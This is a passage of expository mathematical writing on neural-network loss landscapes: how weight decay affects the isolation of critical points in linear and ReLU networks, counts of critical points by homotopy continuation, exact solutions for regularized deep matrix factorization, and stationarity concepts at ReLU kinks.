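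Bottman and colleagues used Lerario's theorem to extend the result to networks of any architecture with a smooth activation and a smooth loss, such as the square loss or cross-entropy. The penalized loss is Morse on the whole parameter space for generic coefficients, meaning that the set of coefficients for which this holds contains a countable intersection of dense open sets. The proof takes a few lines because it uses no property of networks except smoothness. For the same reason, the theorem gives no information about how many critical points there are, which of them are minima, or how close their Hessians are to singular.

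### Two hidden neurons

Now take one input, one output and two hidden neurons:

½(1 − v_1w_1 − v_2w_2)² + ½(a_1v_1² + a_2v_2² + b_1w_1² + b_2w_2²).

A critical point must satisfy a_iv_i = sw_i and b_iw_i = sv_i for both neurons, where s is again the error. A neuron can therefore have nonzero weights only if s² = a_ib_i.

Suppose all four coefficients equal c, with c < 1. Both neurons can then be active at once, and the solutions other than the origin are v_1 = w_1 and v_2 = w_2 with

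v_1² + v_2² = 1 − c.

This is a circle of global minima. Without the penalty, the global minima form a three-dimensional set, so weight decay reduces the dimension of the set but does not isolate the minima.

If a_1b_1 and a_2b_2 are different, at most one neuron can be active at any critical point. When both products are below 1, there are five critical points: the origin and two for each neuron. The four points other than the origin replace the circle. The two for the neuron with the smaller product are the global minima. The two for the other neuron are strict saddles, since switching on the neuron with the smaller product lowers the loss.

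Making the coefficients unequal doesn't always isolate the critical points. With a_1 = b_2 = 0.1 and a_2 = b_1 = 0.4, the products a_1b_1 and a_2b_2 both equal 0.04, and the minima form the ellipse 2w_1² + ½w_2² = 0.8. The set of coefficients with equal products has zero volume.

In this example, every critical point has at least two zero weights when the two products differ, so the theorem about critical points without zero weights does not apply to any of them.

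### Rotations survive weight decay

Most of the basis changes that preserve a linear network's unpenalized loss alter the sum of squared weights, but rotations do not. A hidden layer with at least two neurons has a continuous family of rotations, while a layer with one neuron has only a sign change. If every hidden layer has at least two neurons, then under weight decay any critical point with a nonzero weight can be rotated along a curve of critical points, so only the origin can be isolated.

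Bottman and colleagues prove that the global minima form such continuous families if weight decay is weak enough, every hidden layer has at least two neurons and is at least as wide as the input and output, and the best linear fit is not constant. These conditions ensure that the origin is not a global minimum. Under strong weight decay, the origin can be the only critical point, as in the two-neuron example with c > 1.

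*Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (Kunin et al., 2019) had already described this loss of symmetry for two-layer linear networks that learn to reproduce their input. Weight decay reduces the symmetry from all invertible k × k matrices to the orthogonal ones, where k is the number of hidden neurons. According to *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020), the global minima have no other symmetry. If the penalty is weak enough for all k directions to remain in use, the dimension of the set of global minima therefore falls from k² to k(k − 1)/2, or from 100 to 45 with ten hidden neurons.

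With one hidden neuron there are no continuous rotations, and weight decay can isolate every critical point. Mehta and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two outputs and five training examples. The unpenalized loss has an isolated saddle at the origin, a curve of saddles and a curve of minima. Weight decay of 0.01 reduces each curve to two points, leaving two minima and three saddles. In another of their examples, with two hidden neurons, a curve of minima remains under weight decay until the penalty is strong enough to shrink it to the origin.

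### A penalty that keeps the families

Bottman and colleagues also study a multiplicative penalty, ε‖W_1‖²···‖W_H‖², which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2022. Multiplying one layer by a positive number and dividing another by it leaves this penalty unchanged, so it cannot break the rescaling symmetry of a linear network. For three layers of width one, the penalized loss is

½(1 − xyz)² + εx²y²z².

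The function depends only on the product xyz, and its minima form the surface xyz = 1/(1 + 2ε). The three coordinate axes are still critical. They cross at the origin, so the critical set is not a smooth manifold there, and the function is neither Morse nor Morse–Bott.

The penalty also fails in deep networks with smooth nonlinear activations. The squared norm of each weight matrix is a factor of the penalty, so all the penalty's derivatives up to fifth order are zero on Cooper's core locus, where at least three of the matrices are zero. The points on this locus therefore remain critical, with the same degenerate Hessian.

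That Hessian is nonzero only in the directions of the output bias. If the loss were Morse–Bott, all nearby settings of the other weights would therefore be critical once the output bias was adjusted, and the loss would be the same at all of them. But the loss varies when W_H grows from zero while the other matrices are nonzero, so it is not Morse–Bott.

### Does weight decay work for nonlinear networks?

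Most smooth nonlinear activations do not allow hidden layers to rotate. Bottman and colleagues conjecture that weight decay does make the loss Morse for such networks, given enough data. As a step towards this, they conjecture that with a smooth nonlinear activation and at least two training examples, the unpenalized loss has no continuous rotational symmetry that moves a critical point.

The following example shows that both conjectures need some condition on the data or the activation. Ten inputs lie at the corners of two regular pentagons centred at the origin, with radii 1 and 2 and targets 1 and 4 respectively. The network has one hidden neuron with activation z², so its output is a(w·x + b)² + e. The square loss contains only the first four powers of w·x, and the sums of these powers over the corners of a regular pentagon depend only on the length of w. Rotating w therefore changes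 neither the loss nor the weight decay. A network with w = 0 has constant output and fits worse than the best network with w ≠ 0, so the global minima include whole circles when the weight decay is weak. Adding further pentagons with targets equal to their squared radii gives examples with as much data as we like.

Such data are very special. As of December 2026, the conjecture still appears to be open for typical data and activations such as tanh. Mehta and colleagues cite some numerical evidence for it from earlier experiments with one hidden tanh layer, in which the Hessian eigenvalues that had always been zero became nonzero as soon as weight decay was switched on.

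Bottman and colleagues also show that for almost every polynomial of a given degree, adding weight decay gives a Morse function for all but finitely many values of its coefficient. But network losses are not typical polynomials, and the linear networks above are exceptions. Even proving that a loss has no rotational symmetry would not establish that weight decay makes it Morse, because nobody has characterized the functions for which it does.

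### ReLU networks

These theorems do not cover ReLU networks because ReLU is not smooth at zero. However, Lerario also proved his theorem for functions restricted to a submanifold, and this version gives a weaker result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and the square loss.

The signs of the products w_i·x_k (positive, negative or zero) divide the parameter settings into finitely many groups. Each group is an open subset of a linear subspace, and the loss on it is a polynomial. Along directions within a group, the slopes in opposite directions add up to zero, so at a stationary point both are zero. Every stationary point is therefore a critical point of the loss restricted to its group. For generic coefficients, each restricted loss is Morse and, being a polynomial, has finitely many critical points. The penalized ReLU loss therefore has finitely many stationary points, so all of them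 are isolated, including those at kinks. This argument does not show which of them are minima.

Weight decay can also fail to isolate the critical points of ReLU networks. In *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay* (2025), gradient flow on a particular data set converges to a network whose active neurons all point in the direction of a vector u. At the end of training each neuron is balanced, meaning that its incoming weights have the same length as its outgoing weight a_i. The only other condition is that a_1² + ... + a_k² equals the length of u. The networks that satisfy these conditions form part of a sphere, like the circle in the two-neuron linear network, and all have the same penalized loss. If there are at least two neurons, none of these networks is a global minimum.

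### Finding every critical point by computer

Once the critical points of a linear network are isolated, a computer can list them all, at least when the network is small. The gradient equations are polynomials of degree 2H − 1 in the p weights. By Bézout's theorem, they have at most (2H − 1)^p isolated complex solutions. The Bernshtein–Kushnirenko–Khovanskii (BKK) bound also accounts for which products of weights appear in the equations and is usually much lower.

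Mehta and colleagues find the solutions by homotopy continuation. They start with equations whose solutions are known, such as θ_i^d = 1 for each weight, where d is the degree of the gradient equations. They then gradually change these into the gradient equations and follow every solution numerically. Multiplying the starting equations by a random complex number ensures, with probability one, that paths do not meet along the way. Each path either ends at a solution or goes to infinity, and together the paths reach every isolated solution. The real solutions are the critical points of the network.

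The two-weight loss gives nine paths. Four go to infinity and five end at solutions: the origin, two with s = √(ab) and two with s = −√(ab). If ab < 1, three of the five are real. As ab rises to 1, the two minima merge with the origin, and beyond 1 they become imaginary, leaving one real solution. The method has to follow complex solutions because real ones can disappear. Mehta and colleagues likewise found fewer real critical points on average as they increased the range of the coefficients.

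*Complex Critical Points of Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Bharadwaj and Hoşten, 2023) extended the calculations to more architectures. Both groups drew the data from a normal distribution and the coefficients uniformly between 0 and 1. Mehta and colleagues solved 1,000 random cases per architecture, and Bharadwaj and Hoşten solved 100. The table gives some of their counts, with layer widths listed from input to output.

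| Layer widths | Training examples | Weights | Bézout bound | Complex solutions | Most real solutions seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 1 | 4 | 81 | 9 | 5 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 8 | 6,561 | 33 | 9 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 to 20 | 8 | 6,561 | 225 | 29 |
| 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 12 | 531,441 | 2,537 | 73 |
| 4, 3, 2 | 1 | 18 | 387,420,489 | 73 | 15 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 1 | 12 | 244,140,625 | 641 | 65 |

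The first two rows match the worked examples above. Using more than two training examples does not change the number of complex solutions for widths 2, 2, 2, because the data enter the equations only through XXᵀ and YXᵀ.

For a given architecture and number of examples, almost all data and coefficients give the same number of complex solutions. The number of real solutions varies with the data and coefficients, so the last column gives only the largest number found in a random sample. For widths 2, 2, 2 with two examples, Bharadwaj and Hoşten found at most 25 real solutions, while Mehta and colleagues found 29 in their larger sample.

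The upper bounds are usually far too high. For widths 4, 3, 2, even the BKK bound is 2,146,689, compared with 73 actual solutions. Bharadwaj and Hoşten proved a much lower bound for two-layer networks with one training example. A network with k hidden neurons and q outputs has at most (1 + 4q)^k complex solutions, regardless of the number of inputs. They show that if any incoming weight of a hidden neuron is zero in a solution, all its incoming and outgoing weights are zero, so the neuron can be removed. With j neurons left, there are at most (4q)^j solutions, and adding these up over all subsets of neurons gives the bound. It was exact in all their cases with one hidden neuron, but for widths 4, 3, 2 it gives 729, compared with the actual 73. They leave open how to extend the method to more training examples.

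One can also count critical points without a penalty by treating weights that compute the same function as one solution. *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (2024) does this for convolutional networks with polynomial activations and derives an upper bound on the number of complex critical points for large generic data sets. The bound treats weights that differ only by rescaling the filters as a single critical point and excludes networks with a zero filter.

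### What the lists of critical points reveal

A complete list of critical points can prove that a spurious local minimum exists. Mehta and colleagues found a case with widths 3, 2, 3 and five examples in which the penalized loss has eight local minima, four with loss 7.137 and four with loss 7.168. Each group has four because changing the signs of all the weights of either hidden neuron gives another minimum with the same loss. The unpenalized loss has no spurious minima, so the penalty created the four with the higher loss. They found no spurious minima in 13,000 cases with one hidden layer and one example.

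With three or more layers, a penalty that isolates the critical points can also create bad minima where gradient descent can get stuck. Near the origin, the unpenalized loss changes only at third order or higher, so any penalty with positive coefficients makes the origin a nondegenerate local minimum. For example, adding ½c(x² + y² + z²) to the three-weight loss ½(1 − xyz)² gives a loss of ½ at the origin and 3c/2 at (1, 1, 1). The origin, a saddle of the unpenalized loss, is therefore a spurious minimum of the penalized loss whenever c < 1/3.

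Mehta and colleagues were surprised that saddles with many downhill directions were rare. The form of the Hessian explains this for two-layer networks. Negative curvature can come only from changing both layers together, and this part of the Hessian has as many negative eigenvalues as the rank of G times the number of hidden neurons. The rank of G cannot exceed the number of inputs, outputs or training examples. With two hidden neurons, a saddle can therefore have at most 2 downhill directions for one example, 4 for widths 2, 2, 2 with more examples, and 6 for widths 3, 2, 3 with five examples. These limits equal the largest numbers they observed.

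Mehta and colleagues added a calculation with real data to the journal version of their paper. They trained a two-layer linear network with 11 inputs, two hidden neurons and one output to predict house prices in Boston. With random penalty coefficients, they found five real critical points: the origin and four points where one hidden neuron's weights are all zero. As the coefficients shrank to zero, the loss at all four approached 112.6, compared with 547.5 at the origin, which is a saddle. The end-to-end matrix approached the ordinary linear regression solution.

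This network has 24 weights, as does the largest network in the random tests. Results at this size can disprove general claims about penalized linear networks, but they are weak evidence about how common spurious minima are in large ones. The coefficients, drawn between 0 and 1, also strongly affect the number of real critical points.

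## Exact solutions with weight decay

Homotopy continuation can list the critical points of networks with about two dozen weights. With ordinary weight decay and suitable data, a formula gives them for deep linear networks of any size. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, derive it for the loss

‖W_H···W_1 − M‖² + λ_1‖W_1‖² + ... + λ_H‖W_H‖²,

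where every weight in layer i has the same coefficient λ_i > 0. Up to a constant, this is the square loss with weight decay when XXᵀ is the identity, and M is then the least-squares solution. The layer widths and M are arbitrary, except that a network with width one everywhere needs a separate calculation.

The condition on the inputs makes the result less general. Without a penalty, one could avoid the condition by absorbing any invertible XXᵀ into the first layer, but with weight decay this changes ‖W_1‖² and therefore the penalty. Chen and colleagues leave general inputs to future work.

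### One equation for each singular value

At a critical point, multiply the gradient condition for W_i on the right by W_iᵀ and the one for W_{i+1} on the left by W_{i+1}ᵀ. The terms that involve M are then identical, and subtracting leaves

λ_i W_i W_iᵀ = λ_{i+1} W_{i+1}ᵀ W_{i+1}.

The matrices √λ_i W_i therefore all have the same nonzero singular values, and the left singular vectors of each layer line up with the right singular vectors of the next. The network splits into separate channels. Each channel carries one singular value y of M and has strength σ/√λ_i in layer i. With Λ = λ_1···λ_H, the channel adds a singular value σ^H/√Λ to the end-to-end matrix and contributes

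(σ^H/√Λ − y)² + Hσ²

to the loss. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives

σ^{2H−1} − √Λ y σ^{H−1} + Λσ = 0.

The critical points are exactly the weights of the form

W_1 = Q_1 S_1 Vᵀ,

W_i = Q_i S_i Q_{i−1}ᵀ for 1 < i < H,

W_H = U S_H Q_{H−1}ᵀ.

Here U and V contain the left and right singular vectors of M, in matching pairs but in any order. If singular values repeat, any choice of their singular vectors is allowed. Each S_i is zero except for σ_1/√λ_i, σ_2/√λ_i, ... on its diagonal. The number of σ's equals the bottleneck width, and each σ_j solves the equation for the singular value in position j. The Q_i are arbitrary orthogonal matrices, the same rotations that prevent the loss from being Morse even with weight decay.

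The equation always has the root σ = 0. A positive root must satisfy

y = σ^H/√Λ + √Λ/σ^{H−2}.

For H = 2 the right side is σ²/√Λ + √Λ, so there is one positive root if y > √Λ and none otherwise. For H ≥ 3 the right side goes to infinity both as σ → 0 and as σ → ∞, with a single minimum, of value y_*, in between. There are two positive roots if y > y_*, one if y = y_*, and none if y < y_*. For H = 3, y_* = 4(Λ/27)^{1/4}.

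### Depth two and depth three

With two layers, every critical point is a global minimum or a strict saddle. At a global minimum, each singular value y of M that the bottleneck allows the network to keep is reduced to y − √Λ, or to zero if y is smaller than √Λ. This is consistent with the two-layer spurious minima that Mehta and colleagues found, because their penalty had unequal coefficients within each layer and their inputs were not orthonormal.

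With three or more layers, Chen and colleagues classify the critical points as follows.

| Nonzero σ's | Singular values of M that they carry | Type |
|---|---|---|
| at least one is the smaller of two positive roots | any | strict saddle |
| none is a smaller root | not the largest ones | strict saddle |
| all are the larger of two positive roots | the largest ones | local minimum |
| at least one is a single positive root, none is a smaller root | the largest ones | non-strict saddle |

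The all-zero point, which weight decay always makes a local minimum at these depths, has no nonzero σ's and belongs in the third row.

The smaller root is a local maximum of the channel's loss, so changing that channel's strength in all layers at once lowers the loss at second order. If the network omits a singular value but keeps a smaller one, changing the first and last layers together lowers the loss in proportion to the difference between the two values. Neither change is possible at the points in the third row. To prove that these points are minima, Chen and colleagues show that the loss at any nearby weights is at least the sum of the channel losses for the singular values of the end-to-end matrix at those weights. This sum cannot fall because each channel is already at a local minimum.

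In the earlier 2×2 example, M = [2 1; 1 2] has singular values 3 and 1. Three layers of width 2 with λ_i = 1/3 give y_* ≈ 0.77, so each singular value has two positive roots. Each of the two channels can be at zero, at its smaller root or at its larger root, which gives nine families of critical points. The five that use a smaller root are strict saddles. The table lists the other four.

| Learned value for 3 | Learned value for 1 | Penalized loss | Type |
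|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | spurious local minimum |
| 0 | 0.606 | 9.871 | strict saddle |
| 2.762 | 0 | 3.025 | spurious local minimum |
| 2.762 | 0.606 | 2.897 | global minimum |

With weight decay, the non-strict saddle where the network has learned only the singular value 3 becomes a local minimum. The second channel contributes 1 to the loss when it is off, 1.039 at its smaller root and 0.871 at its larger root, so switching it on lowers the loss but requires crossing a small barrier.

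In general, there are local minima of every rank from zero up to the smaller of the bottleneck width and the number of singular values above y_*. Normally only one of these ranks is globally optimal. Chen and colleagues constructed an example with four layers, 10 inputs, 20 outputs, hidden width 5 and a penalty coefficient of only 10⁻⁴. Its global minimum has loss 39.47, and a spurious local minimum has loss 59.31.

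### Exceptional penalty strengths

Non-strict saddles exist only if y_* equals one of the singular values y_j of M, where j is at most the bottleneck width and the singular values are in decreasing order. After simplification, Chen and colleagues' condition is

Λ = ((H−2)/H)^{H−2} · (H y_j/(2H−2))^{2H−2}.

At depth 3, the exceptional value is Λ = 27y_j⁴/256. In the 2×2 example with equal coefficients, the exceptional values of λ_i are about 0.472 and 2.044. At each of these values, one channel's two positive roots merge, and its loss has an inflection point like that of x³ at x = 0.

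At every other strength, each critical point is either a local minimum or a strict saddle. Chen and colleagues conclude that gradient descent from a random start almost always converges to a local minimum, and does so at a linear rate under a mild condition on the widths. The theorem does not guarantee that this minimum is good, since it could be the all-zero network.

### Three weights with weight decay

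The case that Chen and colleagues set aside, with width one everywhere, shows how strong the penalty must be before zero becomes the best solution. Kamber and Parhi (2026), in *On the Loss Landscape Geometry of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, solve it with a penalty coefficient of λ/H per layer. At depth 3 the loss is

(m − w_1w_2w_3)² + (λ/3)(w_1² + w_2² + w_3²).

For a fixed product ρ, the sum of squares is smallest when all three weights have the same magnitude, and it then equals 3|ρ|^{2/3}. Finding the best product therefore means minimizing

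(m − ρ)² + λ|ρ|^{2/3}.

Suppose m > 0, so that only ρ ≥ 0 matters. A positive ρ beats zero if this expression is below m², which rearranges to

2m > ρ + λρ^{−1/3}.

The right side is smallest at ρ = (λ/3)^{3/4}, where it equals 4(λ/3)^{3/4}. By symmetry, the best product for any m is zero if

|m| < 2(λ/3)^{3/4},

and nonzero if |m| is above this threshold. At the threshold itself, zero and ±(λ/3)^{3/4} (with the sign of m) are equally good.

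For λ = 4 the threshold is about 2.48, so the best product for m = 3, which is above it, is nonzero. This product is the larger solution of ρ + (4/3)ρ^{−1/3} = 3, which is ρ ≈ 1.93, with weights of magnitude 1.245. The penalized loss there is 7.35, compared with 9 at zero. The smaller solution, ρ ≈ 0.097, is a saddle with loss 9.27.

| Target m, for λ = 4 | Nonzero local minimum | All-zero point |
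|---|---|---|
| between 0 and 2.18 | none | global minimum |
| between 2.18 and 2.48 | spurious | global minimum |
| above 2.48 | global minimum | spurious |

With m = 3 there are nine critical points, all isolated: the origin and four for each of the two positive products, one for each choice of signs that gives a positive product. The origin is a spurious minimum, and gradient flow can converge to it from some distance away. If the three weights start at the same positive value, the flow keeps them equal, and they shrink to zero if that value is below 0.459.

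### A unique product and equally sharp minima

Kamber and Parhi extend the result to matrices, assuming that the network has no bottleneck. For a given end-to-end matrix with singular values s_j, the smallest possible penalty is λ times the sum of the s_j^{2/H}. By von Neumann's trace inequality, the best matrix has the same singular vectors as M, so each singular value becomes a separate scalar problem. For H ≥ 3 the threshold is

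τ = ((H−1)/(H−2)) · (λ(H−2)/H)^{H/(2H−2)}.

Singular values of M below τ become zero, and those above it shrink but stay positive. All global minima have the same end-to-end matrix unless M has a singular value equal to τ, and the set of such M has zero volume. If every singular value is below τ, the best end-to-end matrix is zero. Gradient descent on random matrices at depths 3 and 4 also gave a zero product once λ passed the predicted value. Because of the spurious minima, Kamber and Parhi had to search over training settings at every penalty strength to get these results.

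The weights are usually not unique. In the 2×2 example with three layers and λ = 4, the singular value 1 disappears and the best end-to-end matrix is 1.93u_1u_1ᵀ. The weights that produce it at the lowest penalty are

W_1 = 1.245 q_1u_1ᵀ, W_2 = 1.245 q_2q_1ᵀ, W_3 = 1.245 u_1q_2ᵀ,

where q_1 and q_2 are any unit vectors in the plane. Each vector can move around a circle, so the global minima form a torus.

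For width one, Kamber and Parhi also compute the Hessian at the global minima. If each weight has magnitude w, the eigenvalues are 4λ/H, repeated H − 1 times, and

2Hw^{2H−2} + 4λ/H − 2λ.

For λ = 4 and m = 3 at depth 3, the Hessian eigenvalues are 5.33, 5.33 and 11.74 at all four global minima. The theorem also includes minima at zero, but its proof divides by the weights, so it covers only nonzero minima. When H ≥ 3, every eigenvalue at zero is 2λ/H.

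The eigenvalues must be the same at every minimum because the minima differ only in the signs of their weights. Chen and colleagues' formula implies that the eigenvalues also agree for matrices when the best end-to-end matrix is unique, since rotations then connect the global minima without changing distances or the loss. Weight decay therefore removes the large differences in curvature along the valley of ½(1 − vw)².

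For matrices, Kamber and Parhi prove only a lower bound on the sum of the eigenvalues and ask whether any minimum attains it. No minimum does if the best product is nonzero and the network has more than one input or output. The exact sum multiplies the last layer's term by the number of outputs and the first layer's term by the number of inputs, and the bound omits both factors.

### Splitting a ReLU neuron

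In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, weight decay breaks the rescaling symmetry because the balanced rescaling of each neuron has the lowest penalty. *On the (non-)closedness of the set of ReLU networks* (2026) proves for a class of losses that the penalized minimizers stay bounded as the penalty goes to zero. Their only limit points are the smallest-norm minimizers of the unpenalized loss.

Another source of flat directions remains. Suppose one neuron has incoming weights w and outgoing weight a, and all the weights of another are zero. For any γ between 0 and 1, replace the two neurons with

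(√γ w, √γ a) and (√(1−γ) w, √(1−γ) a).

The outputs of the two neurons are γ and 1 − γ times the original neuron's output, so the function does not change. Their squared weights have the same sum as the original's, since γ + (1 − γ) = 1, so the penalty does not change either. Any minimum with one active and one unused neuron is therefore part of a continuum. The earlier duplication, which gives both copies the full incoming weights w, does not preserve the penalty.

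### Convex reformulations

To find out whether the global minima have other flat directions, we need a description of all the minima. Pilanci and Ergen's 2020 convex reformulation provides one. Suppose there are n training examples and the penalty is β/2 times the sum of squared weights.

A neuron's activation pattern is the set of training examples on which it is active. There are finitely many patterns, and the incoming weights that produce a given pattern form a convex cone on which the neuron's output is linear in those weights. A neuron with incoming weights w and outgoing weight a can be described by the vector u = |a|w, and its penalty is β‖u‖ when it is balanced. If two neurons have the same pattern and the same sign of a, adding their vectors gives one neuron with the same total output and no larger penalty. One vector per pattern and sign is therefore enough, and the loss is convex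 in these vectors.

This problem has the same optimal value as the original if the network is wide enough, which takes at most n neurons. It is usually too large to solve exactly, because the number of patterns grows roughly like n^d for d inputs, but it determines the form of the solutions. *Optimal Sets and Solution Paths of ReLU Networks* (Mishkin and Pilanci, 2023) uses it to show that the optimal vectors form a polytope. For the square loss, all global minima give the same outputs on the training data. Each pattern and sign allows only one direction for u, since averaging two optimal solutions with different directions would lower the penalty. Only the lengths can vary, and they satisfy linear equations that keep the outputs fixed.

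The same method covers the other stationary points, each of which is an optimum of the convex problem restricted to some subset of the patterns. *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality* (Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci, 2024) points out that neurons at stationary points can therefore have only finitely many directions. Along a continuous family of stationary points, then, a neuron can grow or shrink but cannot change direction while it is nonzero. These results use Clarke's definition of a stationary point, which requires zero to be an average of limits of nearby gradients and also admits points such as the peak of −|x|.

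### How the minima connect as width grows

An optimal network is called minimal if the outputs of its active neurons on the training data are linearly independent. These networks are the corners of the polytope. Let k_min and k_max be the smallest and largest numbers of active neurons in a minimal network. Kim and colleagues prove the following for the square loss, assuming the optimum is not the all-zero network.

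| Width | Global minima |
|---|---|
| k_min | finitely many, all isolated |
| k_min + 1 or more | some form continuous families |
| k_max | at least one is isolated |
| k_max + 1 or more | none is isolated |
| at least k_min + k_max, or at least n + 1 | all form one connected set |

They illustrate this with one input, two examples at x = −√3 and x = √3, both with target 1, and β = 0.1. The neurons have biases, which the penalty includes, and the square loss has a factor ½. With one neuron, the only optimal function is the constant 0.95, whose penalized loss is 0.0975. With two neurons, this solution becomes a continuous arc, because the neuron can be split in two. Another optimal function, in which each neuron is on for only one of the examples, gives two isolated minima, one for each order of the neurons. With three neurons, weight can move gradually from the constant neuron to the other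 two, and all the global minima are connected.

This symmetric data set may be unusual. Kim and colleagues construct infinitely many other data sets with several optimal functions, but they conjecture that for almost all data the solution is unique up to splitting and reordering neurons. If so, k_min equals k_max, and the global minima would be k_min! isolated points at width k_min and a single connected set at any larger width.

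With n training examples and a width of at least n + 1, a path leads from any weights to any global minimum without the loss ever rising. The outputs of n + 1 neurons on n examples are linearly dependent, so weight can move between neurons without raising the loss until one neuron is unused and can change to lower the loss.

Kim and colleagues also remark that all local minima are global at these widths, but their own data set gives a counterexample. It has any number of nonzero neurons whose slope and bias point in the direction (√3/2, 1/2), with sizes that make the output at x = √3 equal 0.95. All the neurons are off at x = −√3 and stay off under small changes. The penalized loss is 0.549, and no small change lowers it. If there are at least two neurons, all the weight can be moved onto one of them without changing the loss, and another can then switch on for the example at −√3. But the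 gradient is zero along the flat part of this path, so gradient descent does not follow it. Some of Kim and colleagues' runs with three and five neurons got stuck, although Boursier and colleagues showed in 2025 that almost all activation regions of a sufficiently wide network contain no spurious minima.

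## Analysis region by region: ReLU networks and their kinks

The convex reformulation handles a ReLU network by fixing which training examples each neuron is active on, an idea that is also useful without weight decay. An activation region is a set of parameters over which the examples that activate each neuron do not change. Inside a region the square loss is a polynomial in the weights, but many minima lie on the boundaries between regions.

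### One neuron and two examples

Take the network a·max(0, w·x) with one hidden neuron and incoming weights w = (p, q). The training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with targets 1 and −1. The neuron is on for the first example when p > 0 and for the second when q > 0. With the factor ½, the square loss is

L(a, p, q) = ½(a max(0, p) − 1)² + ½(a max(0, q) + 1)².

The planes p = 0 and q = 0 cut the parameter space into four regions.

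| Region | Loss | Critical points inside |
|---|---|---|
| p > 0, q > 0 | ½(ap − 1)² + ½(aq + 1)² | a = 0 and p = q: saddles, loss 1 |
| p > 0, q < 0 | ½(ap − 1)² + ½ | ap = 1: global minima, loss ½ |
| p < 0, q > 0 | ½ + ½(aq + 1)² | aq = −1: global minima, loss ½ |
| p < 0, q < 0 | 1 | every point: spurious local minima |

The loss cannot go below ½ because the neuron's outputs on the two examples never have opposite signs. In the last region the neuron is off for both examples, so the loss is constant.

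At the boundary p = 0 with q < 0, decreasing p leaves the loss at 1, but increasing it switches the neuron on for the first example, and the loss then changes at the rate −a.

| Outgoing weight | Slope towards p > 0 | Type of point |
|---|---|---|
| a > 0 | negative | not stationary |
| a = 0 | zero | saddle |
| a < 0 | positive | spurious local minimum |

The middle row is a saddle because raising a to ε and p to δ gives the loss ½(1 − εδ)² + ½, which is below 1.

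### Substitutes for the gradient

At a kink, the slope in each direction exists but the gradient does not. So far, a stationary point has meant a point where no direction has a negative slope. The last two rows of the table meet this definition, and the first does not.

The convex-duality results use Clarke's weaker definition, under which a point is stationary if zero belongs to its Clarke subdifferential. This is the set of all averages of limits of nearby gradients. For |x| at 0, it is the interval from −1 to 1. On the boundary p = 0, the gradient is zero on one side and tends to (0, −a, 0) on the other, so the points in all three rows of the table are Clarke stationary, including those in the row where the loss falls at first order.

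Laurent and von Brecht (2018), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, give a reason for averaging the gradients on either side of a kink. When gradient descent zigzags across the kink, its total movement combines the two gradients, weighted by the time it spends on each side. This describes a valley such as |x| well, but near the peak of −|x|, descent moves away from the kink instead of zigzagging.

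Tian and So (2023) compare the definitions of stationarity in *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks*. A local minimum has no direction of negative slope, and any point with no such direction is Clarke stationary, but neither converse holds. A theorem about all Clarke stationary points therefore covers every local minimum, along with some points that training would leave.

Even the Clarke subdifferential can be hard to compute. Applying the usual sum and chain rules to each part of the loss can give a set that is too large. For example, |x| − |x| is zero everywhere, so its derivative at 0 is 0, but adding the subdifferentials of the two terms gives the interval from −2 to 2. Tian and So note that papers on ReLU networks often use this enlarged set, and they give an exact condition for when it equals the Clarke subdifferential in a network with one hidden layer.

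Checking slopes directly could also mean searching many regions, because a point on M kinks, counting each pair of a neuron and an example separately, can touch 2^M of them. Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Efficiently testing local optimality and escaping saddles for ReLU networks*, showed that 2M slope checks are enough for one hidden layer when the inputs are in general position. The slope in a direction v of one neuron's incoming weights is a linear function of v plus a term for each example x_k at a kink, which depends only on v·x_k. If the coefficient vector of the linear part is not a linear combination of these x_k, the loss falls in some direction that stays on all the kinks. Otherwise, the slope is a sum of terms that each depend on a single v·x_k. These numbers can vary independently, so it is enough to check each term for both signs. With 20 kinks, 40 checks replace a search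 through about a million regions.

This efficiency depends on the network's structure. Tian and So prove that testing for negative slopes is co-NP-hard for general piecewise linear functions and for the losses of some shallow convolutional networks, so these cases probably have no efficient test. Gradient descent also almost never lands exactly on a kink, and the size of the gradient doesn't show whether one is near. For example, |x| has slope 1 or −1 however close x is to the minimum. For networks with one hidden layer, Tian and So's algorithm estimates the activation pattern of the nearby stationary point and tests a point with that pattern instead of the one gradient descent reached.

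### Hinge loss: no minima inside a region unless it is flat

Laurent and von Brecht study classification with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ), where the label y is 1 or −1 and ŷ is the network's output. An example has zero loss when ŷ has the same sign as y and an absolute value of at least 1. The hinge loss also has a kink, so they use smaller regions, in which the set of examples with zero loss is also fixed.

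Inside such a region, the loss is a constant plus a sum of multilinear forms. A multilinear form is linear in each layer's weights when the other layers are held fixed. If the two targets in the example become labels, then in the region where the neuron is on for both examples and neither has zero loss, the total is

(1 − ap) + (1 + aq) = 2 − ap + aq.

No weight appears squared, so the second derivative with respect to each weight is zero. These second derivatives form the diagonal of the Hessian, so its eigenvalues, which here are √2, −√2 and 0, add up to zero.

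Functions with this property are called harmonic, and the average of a harmonic function over a small sphere equals its value at the centre. At a local minimum, no point on the sphere is lower than the centre, so all of them must be equally high. The loss is then constant near the minimum and, because it is a polynomial, constant throughout the region. The argument works for ReLU and leaky ReLU networks of any depth, fully connected or convolutional, with any number of classes. (A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small slope α instead of setting them to zero.)

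Some local minima are flat, meaning they lie in a region of constant loss or on its edge. All others lie on kinks away from any such region, and Laurent and von Brecht call them sharp. Neither kind is usually isolated. Flat minima inside a region fill an open set, and a sharp minimum with a nonzero hidden neuron lies on a curve of minima created by rescaling.

A sharp minimum always has positive loss. From any point with zero loss, we can multiply the output layer by slightly more than 1 and raise the hidden biases slightly. With the right proportions, no neuron remains at a kink and every example has zero loss with some margin to spare. The original point was therefore on the edge of a flat region.

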